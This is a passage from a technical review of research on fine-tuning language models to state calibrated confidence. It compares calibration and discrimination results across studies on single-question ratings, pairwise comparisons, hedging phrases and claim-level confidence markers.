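Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, math problems from GSM8K and trivia from TriviaQA. They prepared the training examples in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to a question and find the share that match the most common one.
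2. Replace that share with the model's actual accuracy on questions with the same level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, so that the model doesn't just memorize a few fixed values.
4. Train the model to write the most common answer, followed by this confidence.

When GPT-4.1-mini was trained on one of the three datasets and tested on new questions from the same one, its ECE fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. Its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K, from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. Accuracy hardly changed. The test questions were unusually hard because the researchers removed many questions with complete agreement from both the training and test data. This probably made the untrained model look more overconfident than it would on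 the full datasets. It also meant that the test data had the same altered mix of questions as the training data.

The researchers then tested the models on three question sets they had not used for training. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MetaMedQA contains medical cases, and LegalBench tests legal reasoning. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on all three original sets. "Pairs" means the model was trained to say which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly.

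| Training | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE | MetaMedQA AUROC | MetaMedQA ECE | LegalBench AUROC | LegalBench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Single questions | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Pairs | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Training on single questions improved AUROC on all three sets, although the gain on LegalBench was not statistically significant. Calibration transferred less well. ECE fell on the medical and legal questions but was still 0.18 to 0.20, several times higher than on familiar subjects. On TruthfulQA, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18, though the paper doesn't mark this change as significant.

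The labels may explain the problem with TruthfulQA, because they are based on agreement among sampled answers, which doesn't reveal misconceptions that the model repeats. Removing easy questions from the training data may also have made the model too cautious in general, much as class weights do.

Other experiments suggest that performance on new tasks depends on the choice of training questions. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses RL to train models that state a probability distribution instead of a single confidence. Training on HotpotQA's multi-step questions improved results on medical cases from MedCaseReasoning, but training on the medical cases didn't help on HotpotQA. The paper suggests that this may be because the two datasets differ in reasoning complexity.

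Confidence signals inside the model can be just as specific to a subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trained probes to read confidence from hidden states before the model solved a problem. The probes carried over between datasets that required similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and math. EliCal's added layer carried over to the unfamiliar sets in HonestyBench, but those all contained factual questions. A developer who wants one prefix for every subject therefore has good reason to train on several kinds of question, which also makes shortcuts that work on only one topic less useful.

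### From rating one answer to comparing two questions

In the pairwise task, the model sees two questions, says which one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that training on one task, pairwise choices or numerical confidence ratings, didn't improve the other, though it should have if the model used the same internal confidence for both. After training on pairs alone, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single questions did not improve on any of the three unfamiliar sets.

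The evidence in the other direction is more mixed. One of the study's two scores counts how often the model picks the question with the more consistent sampled answers. After training on single questions, this score didn't improve on any of the unfamiliar sets. The other score uses pairs in which the model answers one question correctly and the other wrongly, and counts how often it picks the one it gets right:

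| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Single questions | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pairs | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The increase from 0.66 to 0.74 on MetaMedQA is significant, so single-question training did help the model make some comparisons.

The two tasks also differ in timing, since the model rates a single question after answering it but chooses between two questions before answering either. The weak transfer could come partly from this difference, which would mean that training a model to state its confidence after answering doesn't prepare it to do so well beforehand. The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of switching from rating to comparing.

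Training on both tasks together generally worked better. Across the three unfamiliar sets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single questions was 0.76 after joint training, compared with 0.73 after training on single questions alone. Llama-3.1-70B's was 0.74, compared with 0.70. But Llama's score for picking the question with more consistent answers was lower after joint training (0.66) than after training on pairs alone (0.69). Joint training also adds examples, which may explain some of the gains.

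### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

The accuracy that a confidence phrase stands for can differ between question sets, even if the phrase separates right answers from wrong ones on each set. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* measured this in seven models that had not been trained to use markers, on seven datasets that included math, medicine and law. The phrases could appear anywhere in the reply. On StrategyQA, for example, 65% of the answers that GPT-4o called "fairly certain" were right.

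The researchers calculated these values on each dataset's training questions, then applied them to test questions from the same dataset and from the other six. For comparison, they asked the models for numerical confidence.

| Model | Phrases, same dataset (ECE) | Phrases, other datasets (ECE) | Stated numbers (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
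| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Average of all seven | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Within one dataset, phrases did better than numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But this comparison favors phrases, because the phrases' values came from the model's measured accuracy, while the numbers were not corrected this way. On other datasets, phrases did worse than numbers for six of the seven models.

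Much of the drift follows the difficulty of the dataset. The accuracy of answers marked with a given phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. "Fairly certain" seems to mean roughly "more certain than usual for questions of this kind", so answers marked with it are less accurate when the questions are harder.

The order of the phrases also changed from one dataset to another. The average correlation between their rankings was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The average was still 0.21 when the researchers counted only phrases that appeared at least 100 times, so small samples don't explain the changes.

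*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* at first seems to disagree, but most of the correlation it found between marker rankings came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. It tested 13 models on 11 datasets, measuring how consistent each model's sampled answers were rather than how accurate. The correlation was 0.68 or higher for most models when the absence of a hedge counted as a marker. Without that category, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, at 0.78.

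More capable models were generally more stable in both studies, but not always. When the 2026 study applied a marker's average confidence from one dataset to others, GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Both models used hedges inside their sentences, without any training on what the hedges should mean. The results show the habits that marker training has to overcome, but they don't predict how stable a trained prefix would be. They also suggest starting with a few clearly separate levels instead of many similar phrases.

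### Fine-tuning a model to hedge

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* trained Qwen3-8B to hedge by default. The training data covered only 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with 40 target sentences for each. The researchers set each question's confidence level using semantic uncertainty, which they measured by comparing the meanings of ten sampled answers. GPT-5 and other large models then wrote the target sentences at that level. Most hedges were inside the sentence, though some came first.

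To score the results, a small separate model converted each sentence into a number. Its numbers typically differed from human ratings by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

| Method | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | NQ-Open ECE | NQ-Open AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Untrained, told to hedge when unsure | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
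| Semantic uncertainty | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

On NQ-Open, which was not in the training data, the fine-tuned model's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones as well as semantic uncertainty did, using only one answer per question instead of ten. On new SimpleQA questions, the gain from fine-tuning was small, and a simple instruction to hedge worked better.

Training helped more on the unfamiliar dataset than on the one it used, which is unusual. One possible cause is that the prompt for writing the target sentences included the correct answer. These sentences therefore carry the same risk of made-up answers as other gold-answer targets, and that risk is greatest on a set as hard as SimpleQA. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the paper leaves them out of ECE but counts them as zero confidence in AUROC. If training changed which questions the model refused,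 the ECE scores before and after training cover different sets of answers.

With only 200 training questions, the model had few chances to learn which topics it should be less confident about. The improvement on NQ-Open is therefore consistent with training having brought out a signal the model already had. But the model could also have learned a broader shortcut, such as hedging about rare names.

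### When the measurement changes the winner

A method can also appear to transfer badly because the researchers changed the prompt or the grading along with the questions. Kim and Kang show how much such choices matter. For five open models and four question sets, they fixed each answer, the confidence the model stated after it, and whether it was correct. They then calculated the probability of the answer's tokens after two different prompts. One was the plain question, and the other was the prompt that had produced the answer and asked for a confidence. These are the averages:

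| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Token probability, plain question | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token probability does after the plain question, but worse after the original prompt. Switching between the two prompts clearly reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set by AUROC, and in 8 by ECE.

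Although the ECE scores were equal, the average token probability was 0.15 after the plain question, usually too low, and 0.73 after the original prompt, too high in every combination. A threshold or correction a developer sets for one prompt can therefore fail with another, even on the same questions.

Most of the change came from the instructions. A prompt that asked only for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, almost eliminated the AUROC gap between the two measures. Grading also mattered. With the plain question, requiring an exact match with the gold answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it, shifted the difference in ECE by an average of 0.18.

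Stated confidence also varied with how an answer was worded. When Kim and Kang gave the models correct TriviaQA answers to rate, confidence was 0.11 higher for the standard form of the answer than for another accepted form. Confidence differed by only 0.06 between a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong answer.

A prefix avoids this last problem because it comes before any answer, but it still comes after the instructions. If software reads the probability of a confidence token, as in Self-REF, a new system prompt could shift that probability too. Kim and Kang didn't test trained confidence tokens, so a developer should check the threshold again with the prompt that the finished product uses.

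### One prefix for an answer with many claims

All the evidence so far comes from short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. For a biography with ten claims, a confidence prefix could describe either the share of claims that are true or the chance that all of them are. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the expected share is 0.9, which fits "I'm fairly confident". The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which fits "I doubt this is all correct".

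The share of true claims is usually the more useful target, since almost any long answer contains a mistake. It also works with the Brier penalty. If f is the share that turns out to be true and p is the stated confidence, the expected penalty is

(p − E[f])² + Var(f),

which is lowest when p equals the expected share. A method such as CoCA could use this target by grading claims instead of whole answers. But the prefix would still not show which claims are doubtful. An average of 0.75 could describe ten claims that are each 75% likely, or five certain claims and five coin flips.

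The closest test so far used markers for individual claims. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that other models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its examples include reasoning traces with symbols for high and low confidence, which come before the answer but after the model has started to reason. About 20% of the corpus's factual questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

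The researchers asked models trained on SYNTH what they knew about a given subject. A larger model split each reply into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers then compared replies whose traces had mostly high-confidence symbols with those whose traces had mostly low-confidence ones.

| Model size | Claims supported, confident traces | Claims supported, doubtful traces |
|---|---|---|
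| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, 1 billion active per token | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The symbols predicted factual quality in every model except the smallest. The three larger models also made about 15% to 20% fewer claims after doubtful traces. The paper reports the cleanest separation in the larger models, but the average score dropped most in the 350-million-parameter model. Even after confident traces, at most half of the claims had support, so a confident symbol didn't mean that a claim was almost certainly true. The score also counts a claim as unsupported if the article neither confirms nor contradicts it, so some of the drop may come from vaguer statements rather than false ones.

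The researchers tested the models on 600 Wikipedia articles that were not in SYNTH. The largest model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects it had trained on. Of the claims it did make that Wikipedia could settle, 62% were true, down from 82% on the trained subjects. Refusing more often did not prevent this drop in reliability, so a prefix would have to express it.
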